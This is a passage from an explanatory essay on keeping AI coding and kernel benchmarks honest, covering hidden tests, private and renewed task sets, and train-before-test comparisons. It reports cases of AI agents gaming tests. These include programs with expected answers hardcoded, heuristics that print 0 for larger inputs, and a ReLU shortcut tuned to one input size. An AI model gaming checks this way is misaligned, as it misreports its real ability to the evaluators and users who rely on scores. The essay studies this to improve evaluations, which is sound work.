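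Newer kernel benchmarks have also begun to test unseen input configurations, as Chen, Liu and colleagues note in *MetaKernelBench* (2026). But researchers disagree about whether a kernel should have to work well at input sizes its author was not given. Zhang and colleagues deliberately changed only the values in their hidden tests, not the sizes. They regard specialising to a size as legitimate, because a programmer who knows the size in advance can fix the length of a loop, reserve exactly the right amount of fast memory and load several numbers at once.

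Sakana AI's researchers complain that many generated kernels can't handle the range of input sizes in real applications. But they found that telling their system the input size could make its kernels faster, which supports Zhang and colleagues' point that the size is useful information.

The right rule depends on who will use the kernel. A company that runs one neural network with fixed sizes millions of times a day loses nothing if its kernels are slow at any other sizes. The developers of a general library need kernels that work well at many sizes, so they would learn little from a score at a single size.

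Even if the rules allow specialising, timing a kernel at a new size can show how much its speed depends on the benchmark's size. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut worked only at the benchmark's exact size, so its apparent speed would have dropped to an ordinary level at any other size. A kernel specialised only by fixing its loop lengths would probably lose much less speed.

A benchmark can also report both general and specially tuned performance. AscendGYM, which tests kernels for Huawei's processors, separately measures how well an agent's kernels run across several practical cases, the best speed the agent can reach for a specific size, and what the optimisation cost (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 482*). The first two measures are very close to SPEC's split between base and peak.

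### Why some hidden tests find so little

Hidden tests can catch a program that gives the right answers only on the tests its author could see. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured how well this works in *EVILGENIE* by giving three coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, with tests the agents could read and edit. They held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

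Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, such as programs with the expected answers written into the code. Three relied on heuristics, rules that work on many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

The hidden tests also missed some bad programs. Three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed every visible and hidden test. One of the heuristics in the study tried every possibility for very small inputs and printed 0 for larger ones, on the assumption that 0 was usually the right answer.

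A language model that read the programs did better. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. Gabor and colleagues therefore concluded that hidden tests caught very little that a model judge could not.

On KernelBench, however, hidden inputs exposed faulty kernels on more than a tenth of the tasks. The results differ because the researchers chose their tests differently. The hidden tests in *EVILGENIE* were drawn at random from the same set as the visible ones, so they tended to share the same weaknesses. A heuristic that gives the right answer on 95% of such tests has a 60% chance of passing ten more. Zhang and colleagues chose inputs that the original tests lacked, such as negative numbers, and one negative number is enough to expose a kernel that assumes there are none.

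Bug-fixing benchmarks provide further evidence that targeted tests work. *SWE-ABS* (2026) had a language model write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. It then produced plausible but wrong patches that passed both the existing and the new tests, and wrote further tests to reject them. This strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches. The top five agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, compared with 0.7 points under an earlier method of adding tests. All of the top 30 agents changed rank.

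The model judge's success in *EVILGENIE* may not carry over to harder material. The study had only 12 confirmed hacks, and human reviewers mostly looked at programs that an automatic check had already flagged. Gabor and colleagues also point out that contest problems are short and that judges have done worse on larger codebases. On kernels, Sakana AI's specially tuned model judges classified code as correct or incorrect with only 73 to 82% accuracy, depending on the type of error.

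Lab T's programs contain no tricks, so neither hidden tests nor a model judge would expose its tuning. Only different tasks can show how much it gained from practising on the public ones.

### Private and renewed tasks

A benchmark's owner can keep tasks private, replace them regularly, or do both. The first scores on a new set are especially useful, because models released before the set appeared can't have been trained on it.

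The research firm Artificial Analysis replaced its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks, in October 2026. Pearl (2026) reports in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that 60% of the new version uses private questions or withheld answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released the week before the update, ranked fourth on the old index and ninth on the new one.

This looks like evidence of tuning, and it fits what other researchers found about the same model. But the index also changed what it measures. The physicist Stephen Hsu suggested that American models were ahead in mathematics and science, which the Chinese labs he had spoken to had not made a priority. If the new index gives more weight to those subjects, K3.1 Pro could have fallen without any tuning to the old one. Withholding only the answers protects a benchmark less than withholding the questions, because a lab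 can use a strong model to answer the questions and then train on those answers.

The time needed to write new tasks is a serious obstacle. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the maintainers who wrote its tasks spent more than 40 hours on each one. At that rate, 550 new tasks would take more than 22,000 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work for one person.

Private sets are therefore often small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. Its tasks are about as well protected as tasks can be, but there are only ten of them. The 640 scored runs cover eight combinations of model and scaffold, with an average of eight attempts at each task per combination.

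Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%. If all ten tasks were equally hard for it, the standard error would be about five points. If it always solved some tasks and always failed the others, repeated attempts would add no information and the standard error would be about 15 points. A test this small could expose only a very large gap.

New tasks may also be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. If a benchmark's owner replaces leaked tasks with faulty ones, a model's score may fall for reasons unrelated to tuning.

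Faulty tasks can help reveal whether a model has already seen a benchmark's answers. *EVILGENIE* includes a problem with many correct answers, but its tests accept only one, an arbitrary pair of numbers beginning with 20250126. If the tests were hidden and the instructions gave no hint of that number, a model that produced it would almost certainly have seen the answer before. A benchmark's owner could include a few such problems on purpose and leave them out of the score.

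In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail. The trail would include checks for leaks, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks where one exists. The leaderboard's owner could do most of this without help from the labs.

If tasks are kept private, buyers have to trust whoever holds them. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so it competes with some of the companies whose models it tests. Google researchers wrote *Humanity’s First Exam* and released only about 20% of its prompts, so Google holds the rest of a test on which its own models compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. OpenAI's access to most of FrontierMath raised the same concern. This is a problem even if nobody has cheated, because outsiders can't repeat a test without seeing its tasks.

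Private tasks also become less private with use, because testing a hosted model requires the tasks' owner to send each one to the lab that runs the model. A contract can forbid the lab from keeping the tasks or training on them, but the owner has little way of checking whether the lab complies. With open-weight models, the owner can avoid this problem by running the test on its own computers.

### Giving every model the same practice

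In another approach, called "train before test", the tester gives every model the same additional training on one set of tasks, then compares the models on other tasks of the same kind. If one lab has already trained its model heavily on such tasks, the additional training should help that model less than the others.

Suppose a tester trains the models from Lab S and Lab T on the same 1,000 practice tasks. Lab S's model might improve from 40% to 68% on the benchmark's kind of task, while Lab T's, which had already been trained on such tasks, might improve only from 70% to 72%. Lab T's lead would shrink from 30 points to four, which would suggest that most of it came from preparation. If the lead stayed near 30 points, a better underlying model would be the more likely explanation.

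A base score measures what customers get if they use the released model with ordinary settings. Train before test measures how good a model can become at a type of task after training on it. That is more useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own code, or to a researcher comparing two designs. But Lab T's model may be better at these tasks for someone who uses it as released, and the extra training would hide that.

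Giving every model the same practice also doesn't fully offset differences in how much their labs prepared them. A lab may have spent months on reinforcement learning, and a tester with a small budget can't match that for every other model.

Unlike testing with new or altered tasks, this method requires the ability to change the model. Anyone with enough computing power can train an open-weight model, but only the lab can train a hosted one or offer a service that lets customers train it. Outsiders therefore can't use this method on a lab's best model unless the lab agrees.
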